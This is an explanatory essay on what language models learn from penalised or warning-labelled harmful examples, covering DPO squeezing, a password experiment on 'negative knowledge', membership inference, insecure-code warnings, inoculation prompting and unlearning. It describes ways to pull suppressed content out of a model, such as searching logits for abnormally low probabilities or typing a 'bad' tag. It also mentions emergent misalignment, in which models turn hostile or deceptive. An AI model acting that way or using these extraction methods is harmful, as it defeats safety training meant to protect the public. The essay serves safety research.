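Probability can also move because the rejected answer was already improbable. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, prove for a simplified model that gradient ascent on one token always lowers that token's probability and raises that of the most probable other token. They call this the squeezing effect. It appeared in the four-token example for gradient ascent, where penalising "40" made "50" more likely.

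The effect is stronger when the penalised token is less probable and the model's top token is more probable. Suppose the model gives "50" a probability of 90%, "100" and "200" about 5% each, and "40" just 0.1%. One gradient-ascent step of size 1 penalising "40" raises "50" to 95.5% and more than halves "100" and "200". Because "40" started at only 0.1%, nearly all of the gain comes from "100" and "200", neither of which appears in the training data.

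Ren and Sutherland looked for the same pattern in small Pythia and Qwen models, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, rewordings of both, answers to other questions and unrelated sentences. All of these fell during training. But the total log-probability of the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This was faster than the chosen answers had risen under ordinary fine-tuning (−130 to −90). The most probable tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and a model that gives them too much probability may start repeating phrases.

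The chosen answer offers some protection against squeezing, but only where it shares a context with the rejected one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so at the first token DPO raises the logit of the chosen opening, lowers that of the rejected opening by the same amount, and has no direct effect on the other logits. The "No" and "Never" experiment shows that probability can still move here, because the logits share a hidden state. This balance ends once the answers diverge. A refusal doesn't include an amount of flour, so nothing in it offsets the squeezing where the rejected recipe has "40".

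### Rejected answers from a stronger model

Squeezing matters more when the rejected answers come from another model because, as Ren and Sutherland point out, the trained model is more likely to assign such text a low probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related problem, valley collapse, in which DPO suppresses already improbable outputs far more than others.

In the original DPO recipe, the starting model writes both answers. For preference data from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data. This is sensible when the rejected answers are harmful, but it leaves those answers as improbable under the model as before, or more so.

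The effect of squeezing depends on which answer the weak model was already most likely to give. If it usually refuses a request, squeezing should make refusal more likely. If the prompt contains a jailbreak that works on the weak model, its most likely answer may be a harmful one of its own, and squeezing could make that answer more likely. In the ulmet case, the weak model would then write a recipe with its own wrong guess of 50 grams of flour. Training on the chosen refusal would counteract this effect at the start of the answer. No one seems to have run this experiment.

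Ren and Sutherland's remedy would be a bad idea here. Before DPO, they fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO starts to penalize them. This worked well on ordinary chat data, where both answers are often reasonable. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons against those of a model trained without the extra step when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60% when Claude was. If the rejected answers were a stronger model's harmful outputs, the extra step would be distillation. The weak model would learn to write the recipes, including the 40 grams, and DPO would then train it not to show them.

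Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, instead weaken the penalty on rejected answers that the model already finds improbable. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by a weight:

weight = σ((average log-probability per token − floor) / τ)

The developer sets the floor, below which an answer counts as too easy to be worth penalising, and τ, which controls how gradually the weight falls. With a floor of −2 and τ of 0.5, an answer with an average of −0.8 keeps 92% of its weight and one with an average of −4 keeps about 2%. Zhang and colleagues also take most of their negatives from the model's own outputs. They tested the method on models that describe images, and it beat ordinary DPO on every benchmark they report.

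For harmful negatives, such a weight would reduce both the squeezing and the direct penalty on very unfamiliar text. But like Starling's threshold, it depends on an average over the whole answer, so it would barely weaken the penalty on one surprising quantity in an otherwise predictable recipe.

### What the rejected answers contribute

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, measured the effects of chosen and rejected answers separately. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and had the finished model answer a separate set of questions. Then, at earlier training checkpoints, they calculated whether the updates from the chosen answers and from the rejected answers each made the finished model's answers more or less probable.

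Early in training, the chosen answers moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected answers held it back. From about step 3,500, the rejected answers also moved the model towards its final answers, and after about step 5,500, the chosen answers held it back. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting to the chosen answers by then.

Next, they trained one model without rejected answers for the first 3,000 steps and continued another from step 6,000 without chosen answers. Each change lowered the model's win rate against its pre-DPO version, made training less stable, or did both. So the rejected answers were useful early on, even while they pushed the model away from the final answers. Wang and colleagues interpret the rejected answers at this stage as a regulariser that stops the model from fitting the chosen answers too closely.

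For the later stage, the researchers use Ren and Sutherland's explanation that lowering the probability of rejected answers raises the probability of other answers that were already likely, many of which are good by that point in training. The chosen answers are still needed to keep the model from collapsing. When the researchers gradually shifted the emphasis from chosen to rejected answers, two of the three schedules they first showed led to a marked decline late in training, when the rejected answers dominated.

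But the early rejected answers may matter less than the first test suggests. The schedule they later selected for Pythia used no rejected answers for the first 2,500 steps. Schedules of this type often beat ordinary DPO; on a small Qwen model, their win rates were 84–88%, compared with 72% for DPO. A model trained without rejected answers is worse at step 3,000, but it can apparently catch up if they are added later.

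These experiments measured how highly a judge rated answers to everyday requests. A model can improve on that measure without learning facts from the rejected text, and the proposed explanation doesn't require it to learn any.

### A behaviour leak, with the model's own knowledge

Displacement is good evidence of a behaviour leak. In the refusal experiment, each model had written both answers in every pair, so the data contained only answers it could already produce. After training, Llama complied with two thirds of the unsafe prompts, up from about a quarter. Any knowledge in those answers was already in the model before training, though nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

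There is some reason to expect that probability taken from a rejected answer rarely moves to a correct answer the model didn't already favour. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies found that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are right and moving probability away from them does damage. A dangerous procedure with many exact steps also has few correct versions.

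If a safety test finds that a weak model gives more harmful answers after training against a stronger model's answers, the increase doesn't show that the weak model learned anything from them, because displacement could produce the same increase from the weak model's own knowledge. An evaluator would have to check the details of the new answers. Displacement predicts a recipe with 50 grams of flour, while one with 40 grams would point to a content leak.

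Content could also leak alongside displacement, since DPO may leave the same trace of "40" in the weights as gradient ascent does. Razin, Ren, Wang and their colleagues could have missed such a leak because they tracked probabilities, refusals and win rates, and none of them tried to recover facts that appeared only in the rejected answers.

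## The password experiment: producing text that was only ever penalised

Working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2023, Roger ran the closest existing test of a content leak. The experiment addresses the worry that a model penalised for exploiting a bug may memorise the bug in order to avoid it, and could then write it into other code. Roger calls information that a model learns from penalised text *negative knowledge*.

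A model could use negative knowledge when someone asks for code with bugs in it. Training could also encourage it to do so. If some penalised texts contain correct functions that appear nowhere else in the training data, training the model to write correct functions would reward it for drawing on penalised text. Reproducing those functions is harmless, but the model might also start drawing on text the developer never wanted to see again, such as the bug. The experiment tests whether this happens.

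### Passwords with nothing to guess from

The model was Pythia-160M, with 160 million weights. Its task was to write passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn at random from the same set of 26. There are about 4.4 × 10²² such passwords, and knowing one doesn't help to predict another. A model that hasn't memorised a password can give each of its tokens a probability of only 1 in 26 on average, or about 3.8%.

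Roger generated 2,560 passwords to penalise and repeated each one 60 times in the training data. Every password followed the prefix "regular" or "reverse". Training taught the model to avoid these passwords after "regular" but to write 95% of them after "reverse". Roger held out the other 5%.

| Passwords | Number | After "regular" | After "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful negatives | 2,432 | Penalised | Trained as correct |
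| Held-out negatives | 128 | Penalised | Never shown |
| Random passwords | New each time | Trained as correct | Never shown |

The model is never trained to write a held-out password after either prefix. It can't work these passwords out from the useful ones, because all the passwords are random. So if it gives them a better-than-chance probability after "reverse", the information must have come from the penalised examples.

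### Three phases of training

In the first phase, the model learned the format by training on 8,192 random passwords that each followed "regular", until it gave each of the 26 tokens about the right probability.

The second phase trained the model from the first phase further, using DPO. In each pair, a new random password was the chosen answer and one of the 2,560 negatives was the rejected one. The two kinds of password look alike, so the model had to memorise the negatives to tell them apart. Most safety training doesn't require such memorisation, because a refusal and a harmful answer differ from the first word.

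The third phase continued the training from the first two phases and added ordinary fine-tuning on the useful negatives after "reverse". The model could learn to write only those 2,432 passwords, or it could learn the more general rule that "reverse" calls for any password it has learned to avoid.

Roger illustrates the general rule with a simple circuit. One part of the network recognises the start of a memorised password and identifies the next token. Another part carries a signal of −1 after "regular" and +1 after "reverse". The network multiplies the two, so the same memory can lower or raise a token's probability. Suppose the memory shifts the token's logit by 3 in either direction, and the other 25 tokens have logits of 0. The memorised token's probability is then 0.2% after "regular" and 45% after "reverse". If all the passwords share one signal, training on the useful negatives would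 unlock the held-out ones too.

This phase is much like the recovery test, but it doesn't need a separately trained control, because a model without the knowledge would score at chance. Unlike the recovery test, the third phase also kept penalising the held-out passwords after "regular", which may have made them harder to bring out.

### A 13% increase

Over eight runs with different passwords, the held-out tokens became on average 13% more likely than chance, raising a typical token's probability from about 3.8% to 4.3%. For the circuit, that is a logit increase of only 0.13, compared with 3 units in the example.

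For a whole password, the increases multiply:

1.13¹⁶ ≈ 7

A typical held-out password was therefore about seven times as likely as it would be by chance, but its probability was still only about 1 in 6 × 10²¹. At a billion guesses per second, finding it would take around 200,000 years on average. Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so a sevenfold increase in probability supplies fewer than three of the roughly 75 bits in a random password.

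However, the 13% is an average, and individual passwords may differ widely. The same 13% would result if the model had memorised about five of the 128 held-out passwords and could write them in full, with the rest at chance. It seems more likely that such a small model learned a little about every password, but the average is consistent with both. The difference would matter for harmful answers, because one complete set of instructions is worse than slight hints of many.

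The 13% is also a peak value. Roger measured the probability of the held-out passwords throughout the third phase and reported the highest value. The curves rise above chance only temporarily, and the model didn't settle into using its negative knowledge.

Taking the highest of many noisy measurements tends to exaggerate an effect. To check for this, Roger applied the same measure to random passwords, which scored slightly below chance, so this bias doesn't seem to explain the result. A statistical test put the probability of such an increase occurring by chance below 0.0003. The effect is probably real, but it is small and brief.

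### What the effect required

The held-out passwords rose above chance only when the training used different prefixes for penalised and wanted passwords. This makes sense because, without different prefixes, the third phase would both raise and lower the probability of the useful negatives in the same context.

The effect also required freezing the weights in half of the network during the second phase. One sentence in the results refers to the first half, but the method description and a figure caption refer to the second, and only the second fits the explanation in the forum post, *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*. If the network stored the passwords in its last step, where it computes the logits, no later layer could use them differently in another context. Freezing the second half forces the network to store them in earlier layers, so later layers can still use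 them. Roger expects freezing to matter less in much larger networks.

The effect appeared only when fewer than 25% of the passwords were held out, and then only in some of the Pythia models. An update to the forum post includes results for models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights, but the experiment doesn't establish that larger models leak more.

The limit on the held-out share is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the result to safety training. It means the model had to learn to write more than three quarters of the penalised passwords in another context. A developer wouldn't normally train a model to refuse a set of harmful answers and also to write most of them after a different prompt. But if the model's weights are downloadable, anyone who has some of the harmful answers could later fine-tune the model on them and see whether it begins to produce the others.

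### What an abnormally low probability reveals

The 13% measures what the model tended to write after "reverse". The penalty also left a trace after "regular", where training made the negatives very improbable. Roger points out that a user who can see the model's logits could extract sensitive information by looking for abnormally low ones.

With these passwords, the user would have to search a little. Nearly 100 of the 2,560 negatives start with any given token, as does one in 26 of the random passwords that the model should write, so the first token reveals little. But at most 2,560 of the 456,976 possible four-token openings belong to a penalised password, so by the fourth token an abnormally low probability can identify a single password. The user could check every opening, pick out those with abnormally low probabilities and follow the lowest probabilities to the end. The first step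 would mean reading about half a million probabilities, which is far less work than making 10²¹ guesses.

The search might not recover every token. DPO lowers the total log-probability of the password, so training could sharply reduce the probabilities of a few tokens and leave the others near 1 in 26. Nobody seems to have published an attempt at this search. Even so, the low probabilities after "regular" are better evidence of memorisation than the 13%. The model can't give these passwords much lower probabilities than random ones unless its weights contain information about which passwords they are.

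The search is harder in ordinary text than in a password. Every password token should have a probability near 3.8%, so one at 0.01% stands out. In an ulmet recipe, any number may be improbable even without the penalty, so the user would have to compare the probabilities before and after it. This is possible if the developer started from a public model.

### Objections to the experiment

The setup is artificial in ways that favour memorisation. The model had nothing to learn except random passwords, and it was trained on each one 60 times, while Starling was probably trained on each harmful conversation at most once. Roger describes the setup as a worst-case toy setting and makes no claim about what would happen in practice.

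In another respect, passwords are a hard test, because the model has to store 16 unrelated tokens. The dangerous part of a harmful answer may be one number or the name of one ingredient, and a model that already knows most of the procedure may need only that detail. It could also remember text much better when the text fits what it already knows. These differences have opposite effects on leakage, so the 13% is a poor estimate of how much a real recipe would leak.

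In the forum discussion, a commenter compared the result with earlier work on "out-of-context meta-learning". The commenter said researchers had trained a model on a set of documents, then on texts that required knowledge from some of them, and that the model also began to use knowledge from the other documents. Roger agreed that the password experiment uses the same kind of technique. The comparison makes the spread from useful to held-out passwords less surprising, although the documents in the earlier work weren't penalised.

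Another commenter asked about a theoretical paper on eliciting bad behaviour with long enough prompts. Roger set it aside, as he did ordinary jailbreaks, because it concerns a model that already knows how to write bad things.

Roger also doubted that the real network contains anything as neat as the circuit, which would have unlocked the held-out passwords completely. The slight effect might instead be "leakage" between neighbouring directions in the network's internal state. Roger suggested studying the mechanism with passwords of only one or two tokens from a much larger alphabet, though the effect might then disappear.

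There seems to be no published replication, though one run took only about 20 minutes on a single data-centre GPU. A test with more realistic text, which Roger listed as further work, would be more useful than another run with passwords. Until then, the forum post advises AI labs to limit sensitive information even in the lowest-reward examples, or to show that this kind of leak is very unlikely in their training.

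### Detecting which pairs a developer used

Privacy researchers have tested something close to the argument from low probabilities, using ordinary text. In *membership inference*, someone who has a text tries to tell whether a developer trained a model on it. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) did this for preference pairs by comparing each answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under a reference model, usually the version before preference training. An unusually large rise suggests that the training data included the answer as a chosen one, and an unusually large fall suggests that it was included as a rejected one.

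They tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, trained on pairs of answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. The scores below give the chance that a random training example is rated more likely to be training data than a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. PPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the pairs train a reward model, and the language model learns only from the reward model's scores for its own answers.

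| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

DPO left a trace of the rejected answers that was almost as easy to detect as that of the chosen ones. Some of the attack's 0.76 score on rejected answers may not come from the penalty, since the attack already scored 0.61 on a model fine-tuned only on the chosen answers. The attack also worked when the reference model wasn't an exact match. With OpenLLaMA, another open model, it still scored 0.73 on rejected answers when the 3-billion-weight version was the reference for the 7-billion-weight one.

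Roger used DPO in the password experiment because memorising the passwords would take much longer with reinforcement learning, but expected long reinforcement learning runs to produce the same result. With PPO, however, the pairs left almost no trace in the language model. This doesn't directly contradict that expectation, because the model in the bug case would have written the penalised text itself. But it suggests that harmful answers from a stronger model leave less of a trace in the language model if they are used only to train a reward model.

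In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference when they tested whether models copy training examples. Examples used only to train the reward model rarely reappeared in the final model's output. Learning directly from preference pairs, with a method related to DPO, made copying more likely. They expected rewards to cause memorisation, so they tested for it with examples labelled as good. Their data also included 1,503 bad examples containing file paths, but they didn't test whether the model could reproduce those.

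Membership inference is weaker than extraction because the attacker has to supply the text. It could help someone choose between a few candidates, such as versions of a recipe with different amounts of flour. But if the 0.76 held for a list of 100 candidates, the true text would rank only about 25th on average. Candidates that differ in a single number would probably be even harder to tell apart, because they share most of their text.

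The trace also depends on the data. When Feng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to prefer positive film reviews over negative ones, the score for whole pairs was only 0.56. They attribute this to the task being easy. The model could distinguish the chosen from the rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy within the first fifth of a pass through the data, so there was little need to memorise particular reviews. Their theory also predicts greater risk with smaller datasets, and collections of harmful answers are often small.

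These experiments made three passes through the pairs, but Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, found a trace of the training pairs after only one. Their attacker knew both answers in a pair and had to guess which one people preferred. A model that has learned people's preferences should also guess better on new pairs, so they subtracted the improvement on unseen pairs from the improvement on training pairs. If accuracy rises from 55% to 75% on training pairs and from 55% to 65% on unseen ones, the difference is 10 points. With ordinary DPO, the difference was between 7.4 and 9.8 points on three datasets. The ordinary version apparently included fine-tuning on the preferred answers beforehand, so the rejected answers may not have caused the whole difference.

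Developers can limit each example's influence by adding noise during training, an approach called differential privacy. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that this didn't sufficiently protect models trained with DPO from Feng's attack. The attack did little better than guessing when the models were instead trained on synthetic pairs, which the researchers generated from the real ones with privacy protections. But a synthetic version of a harmful answer could still contain the dangerous detail.

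### Made-up identifiers in rejected answers

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, ran an experiment closer to training on harmful completions as negative examples. They invented 100 private identifiers and wrote preference pairs in which the rejected answer revealed one and the chosen answer didn't. They mixed these with ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and trained Gemma 2 2B on them with DPO.

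The identifiers' average log-probability per token was −31.9 for the model trained on the mixture with the most privacy pairs, and −7.3 for a model trained without those pairs. These values correspond to per-token probabilities of about 1 in 70 trillion and 1 in 1,600. Yang and colleagues treat a lower value as a weaker sign of memorisation, but it could be a stronger one, because a model that suppresses 100 specific strings has stored information about them.

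It matters whether training suppressed these particular identifiers or anything that looked like one. Measuring identifiers from outside the training pool would have answered this directly, but the researchers didn't do that. They did run a version of Feng's attack, comparing pairs the model had trained on with pairs from the same pool that it hadn't. Scores for the privacy pairs averaged between 0.47 and 0.54, about what guessing would produce. Scores for the ordinary pairs in the same models averaged between 0.66 and 0.81, so the attack itself worked.

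This suggests that the model mostly learned a general rule against revealing identifiers. As with the film reviews, a simple feature separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones, so the model didn't need to memorise the details. A simple feature also separates a refusal from a harmful recipe, so training on such pairs may leak much less than the password experiment suggests.

The evidence is thin, though. Each model trained for only 100 steps, and the scores come from three runs with small test sets and varied widely between runs. The attack also scored whole answers, so ordinary words might have hidden a trace of the identifier. Yang and colleagues didn't try to make the model produce the identifiers. A stronger experiment would train the models for longer, compare the penalised identifiers with new ones of the same form, and then apply the recovery test.

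## Vulnerable code with warning labels

Gradient ascent, unlikelihood training and DPO all mark a negative example numerically, through a loss that falls when the text becomes less probable (for DPO, relative to the chosen answer). A warning label such as "DO NOT USE" marks it only verbally, and the loss is the ordinary one for the whole document:

loss = −log p(warning) − log p(bad text after the warning)

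If a weak model gives the "40" in an ulmet recipe a probability of 0.001, ordinary training pushes the token's logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.999, and gradient ascent would push it down with the same magnitude.

The developer hopes the model will learn to write the bad text only after a warning. Models can learn such distinctions, as Roger's "regular" and "reverse" prefixes showed, but that training included a penalty that lowered the passwords' probability after one of the prefixes. A warning alone adds no such penalty, so only the good examples in the training data can lower the bad text's probability in other contexts, by teaching the model what to write when there is no warning.

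### Code marked "DO NOT USE"

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar tested warnings on insecure code by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on five kinds of data, each mixed with clean code. The models then answered new requests for database queries, file operations and login checks, which are easy to write insecurely by mistake.

| Fine-tuning data | Vulnerable outputs | Outputs with warning text |
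|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code, presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code, wrapped in warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions in fiction and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Explicitly secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection and advises developers to treat negative examples of this kind as positive ones. The proposed explanation is that a model learns what tends to follow a context without learning why. In the training data, vulnerable code follows "DO NOT USE", so the model learns to write the two together.

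Enkhbayar also studied another small model, Gemma 2 2B, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into separate features. One feature associated with code execution had a strength of 150–180 when the model wrote vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar takes this as a sign that the model doesn't separate warning about a vulnerability from producing one. But a feature that tracks vulnerable code should be active whether or not the code comes with a warning, and the model could still represent the warning elsewhere.

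### How much could the test have missed?

The paper doesn't give the number of outputs per condition. All six rates of vulnerable code are multiples of one thirtieth, so the number was probably 30. The comparison between plain and warned code would then be 25 vulnerable outputs against 23.

A difference that small could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.75), but the test could also have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 13-point increase to a 27-point reduction. To reach the usual threshold for significance, the warnings would have had to cut the number of vulnerable outputs from 25 to 17. The test could therefore have found no significant difference even if the warnings prevented a quarter of the vulnerable outputs.

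The evidence for the smaller differences in the table is weaker still. The apparent doubling of vulnerable code with prose descriptions rests on 10 outputs against 5 (p ≈ 0.23), and the apparent benefit of secure code is a difference of two outputs. The gap between the warning-trained model and the untrained one, 23 against 5, is far too big to be chance. Training on code with warnings therefore made the model write vulnerable code much more often, but it remains unclear whether the warnings reduced the effect.

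The study also warrants caution because it has one author, covers one domain, uses models of at most 3 billion weights, and reports no repeated training runs. Some of its numbers are also hard to reconcile. It reports a rise from 7% to 20% in a test of different system prompts and a rate of 88% in a test of suppressing features, but doesn't explain how either result relates to the 76.7%.

### Is a warned vulnerability the same failure?

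The warning-trained model printed the warning in every output, including the about seven without vulnerable code, even though its training data also contained clean code. It therefore always created the context in which it had learned to write vulnerable code. The experiment doesn't show what it would have written without a warning.

A developer could easily check that by stopping the model from generating the words "DO NOT USE" and measuring the rate again. They could also leave the warning out of the loss during training, so that the model learns what follows a warning without learning to write one. Enkhbayar reports neither test.

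A programmer who asks for a login page and gets code headed "DO NOT USE" can discard it, but might put the same code into a product if it had no warning. The warning doesn't help when an automated system runs whatever the model writes. It also doesn't protect the public when the output is a dangerous recipe, because it won't deter someone who wants to cause harm.

The measured increase is also a behaviour leak, but it may not be a content leak. The original model already wrote vulnerable code in about five of 30 outputs, and the flaws that Enkhbayar names, such as SQL injection, are well known, so fine-tuning may have taught the model little new about security.

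### Conditional training

An older method uses labels more successfully. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million weights from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. For one set of models, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of the sentence based on that score. They trained on all of it, including the tags, with the ordinary loss. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" tag.

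The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. The same classifier assigned the tags and judged the results, which may make the method look better than it is. But the improvement also held when another model searched for ten rounds for prompts that would provoke toxic replies.

The crucial difference from Enkhbayar's experiment may be how the model generates text. According to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the researchers set the probability of both tags to zero when they sampled text in the toxicity tests, so the model could never write a "bad" tag and continue from there.

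Korbak and colleagues also compared tags with a numerical penalty, called unlikelihood training, on the same data. Unlikelihood training was by far the best method at resisting hostile prompts for toxic text, but the resulting model was very bad at predicting the last word of a passage. The method was the worst at resisting prompts for private information such as email addresses. The tagged models roughly matched ordinary ones on language tests but did worse at programming. Every method left weaknesses, and scores were still getting worse after ten rounds of hostile prompts.

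Later research suggests that tags work better when they are present from the start of training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a tag at random points in unsafe text while pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model. During generation, they discarded the half of the candidate continuations that the model predicted were most likely to be followed by the tag. After they fine-tuned the model on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 30% when the tags had appeared only in fine-tuning.

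Labels can also separate secure code from vulnerable code. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, trained two prefixes for a model with 2.7 billion weights, using about 1,600 programs from real security fixes. Each prefix is a sequence of numbers that goes into the model ahead of the prompt, and the model's weights stay fixed. Without a prefix, 59.1% of the model's programs were secure. The "secure" prefix raised this to 92.3%, and the "vulnerable" one lowered it to 36.8%. The training included a loss that contrasts the two versions of each program, so the method mixes verbal and numerical marking. The results still show that a model can learn to write vulnerable code in one context and avoid it in another.

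Korbak and colleagues used labels so that their models could learn from undesirable text without imitating it. But if the weights are public, any user can type the "bad" tag, and a model that has learned what follows that tag can then produce it.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

A label may work better if it is worded as a request for the behaviour rather than a prohibition. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, though it still often used capitals.

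Tan and colleagues used the same technique with insecure code. Training a model on such code can make it hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated this effect, but the model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. They suggest this is because the instruction described general malice rather than the specific habit of writing insecure code.

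Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. This is consistent with the formula for ordinary training, in which the push on a token is one minus its probability. Suppose a model gives the first token of an insecure line a probability of 0.05 by default and 0.6 when told to write insecure code. The push on that token is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.4 with it. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, report that instructions which bring out more of the bad behaviour before training leave less of it afterwards. A prohibition might do the opposite if it makes the bad text less expected. That could partly explain what went wrong with "DO NOT USE", although a comment that announces a vulnerable example may also make one more likely. Nobody seems to have compared the two on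 the same code.

The behaviour doesn't disappear, though. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts tend to revive it when they put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training, even if the wording differs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the English instruction with an invented "quarantine" token, which should be harder to trigger by accident. Related cues still brought out misaligned behaviour, and a negated version of the training instruction often did too. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes attempts to prevent this, including a password that the developer can block and a small set of extra weights that users can't enter as text.

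### Facts get past the label

All of this should work less well for facts. An instruction to reveal secret recipes can raise the probability that a weak model gives to an ulmet recipe, but not to the specific quantity of 40 grams of chestnut flour. The probability of "40" stays near 0.001, so the push on it stays near 0.999. Training therefore pushes the model to store the quantity as strongly as it would without a label.

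Experiments with false facts support this. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of invented documents to make it believe false claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. They then added a disclaimer to the top of every document, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. The disclaimers weakened belief in absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When asked, the model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy.

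This model is much larger than Enkhbayar's, so warnings don't fail only in small models. A warning on a harmful answer should be even less effective at keeping the model from learning the facts in it, because the warning marks the answer as dangerous, not as false.

One kind of label did prevent the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt set out the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true. When tested without that prompt, the trained model did not believe the claims. The researchers think a role-playing part of the model absorbed the training. A simpler possibility is that the model could copy the claims from the prompt, so it had little to learn. The same approach worked less well in documents, so copying may not be the whole explanation. The test measured belief, so the model may still have remembered the claims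 without believing them.

Their standard method shows the difference between behaviour and content most clearly. Without a tag, the trained model tended to mention the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. When the researchers put a tag in front of each document, excluded the tag from the loss and mixed in ordinary web text, the model mostly stopped doing this, but it still treated the fact as true when a question called for it. A label can thus limit a behaviour leak, at least until someone finds a prompt that gets around it, but the content leak remains.

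To keep the content out, a developer has to remove the text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical tokens out of pretraining data, and their largest models then needed 7,000 times as much compute to learn medicine. Removal may make a model's behaviour less safe, since Maini and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on the safest text complied with slightly more harmful requests than one pretrained on everything (43.8% against 38.8%). But Rathi and Radford report that developers can still align a filtered model on the subject it never learned, so a model may not need the dangerous details to refuse.

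## Unlearning: penalising answers a model knows and answers it does not

Developers can filter dangerous text out of the data only before training. Once a model has learned something unwanted, they can try unlearning, which often uses the same penalties as training against harmful completions. But penalising an answer the model can already write may have very different effects from penalising one it has never seen, and a stronger model's harmful answers can contain both familiar and unfamiliar material.

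### Slowing down gradient ascent

Most unlearning experiments use facts the model knows. A common benchmark, TOFU, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one trained only on the others.

Gradient ascent does badly on this test. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used it to make a Llama 2 model forget two of the authors. Forgetting peaked at the sixth training step. After that, the model quickly became less like one that had never seen those authors, and its general ability collapsed too. Models that collapsed this way wrote gibberish. As with Starling, the cause is that the push on an answer doesn't weaken as the answer becomes unlikely.

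Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO without the chosen answer:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the current probability of the unwanted answer and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. The resulting push is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so the weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.54 once the answer's log-probability has dropped by 10, 0.24 after a drop of 20, and 0.01 after a drop of 50. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters by a distance roughly proportional to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows with the logarithm of that number.

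In tests of forgetting 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors made the model forget convincingly and keep most of its other abilities. The model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but wrongly. The ordinary training also improved the forgetting, up to a point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts.

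However, the benchmark's standard for forgetting is lenient. It uses a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model that was not trained on the forgotten authors, and counts a p-value above 0.05 as success, which only means the test found no clear difference. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the forgotten answers when researchers fine-tuned them on those answers again.

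NPO also does little to address the concern about stronger models' answers. Its weight, like DPO's, applies to the whole answer and does not depend on how familiar the answer initially was to the model. The push is therefore still strongest on unexpected details such as the 40 grams.

### Harmful answers from a similar model

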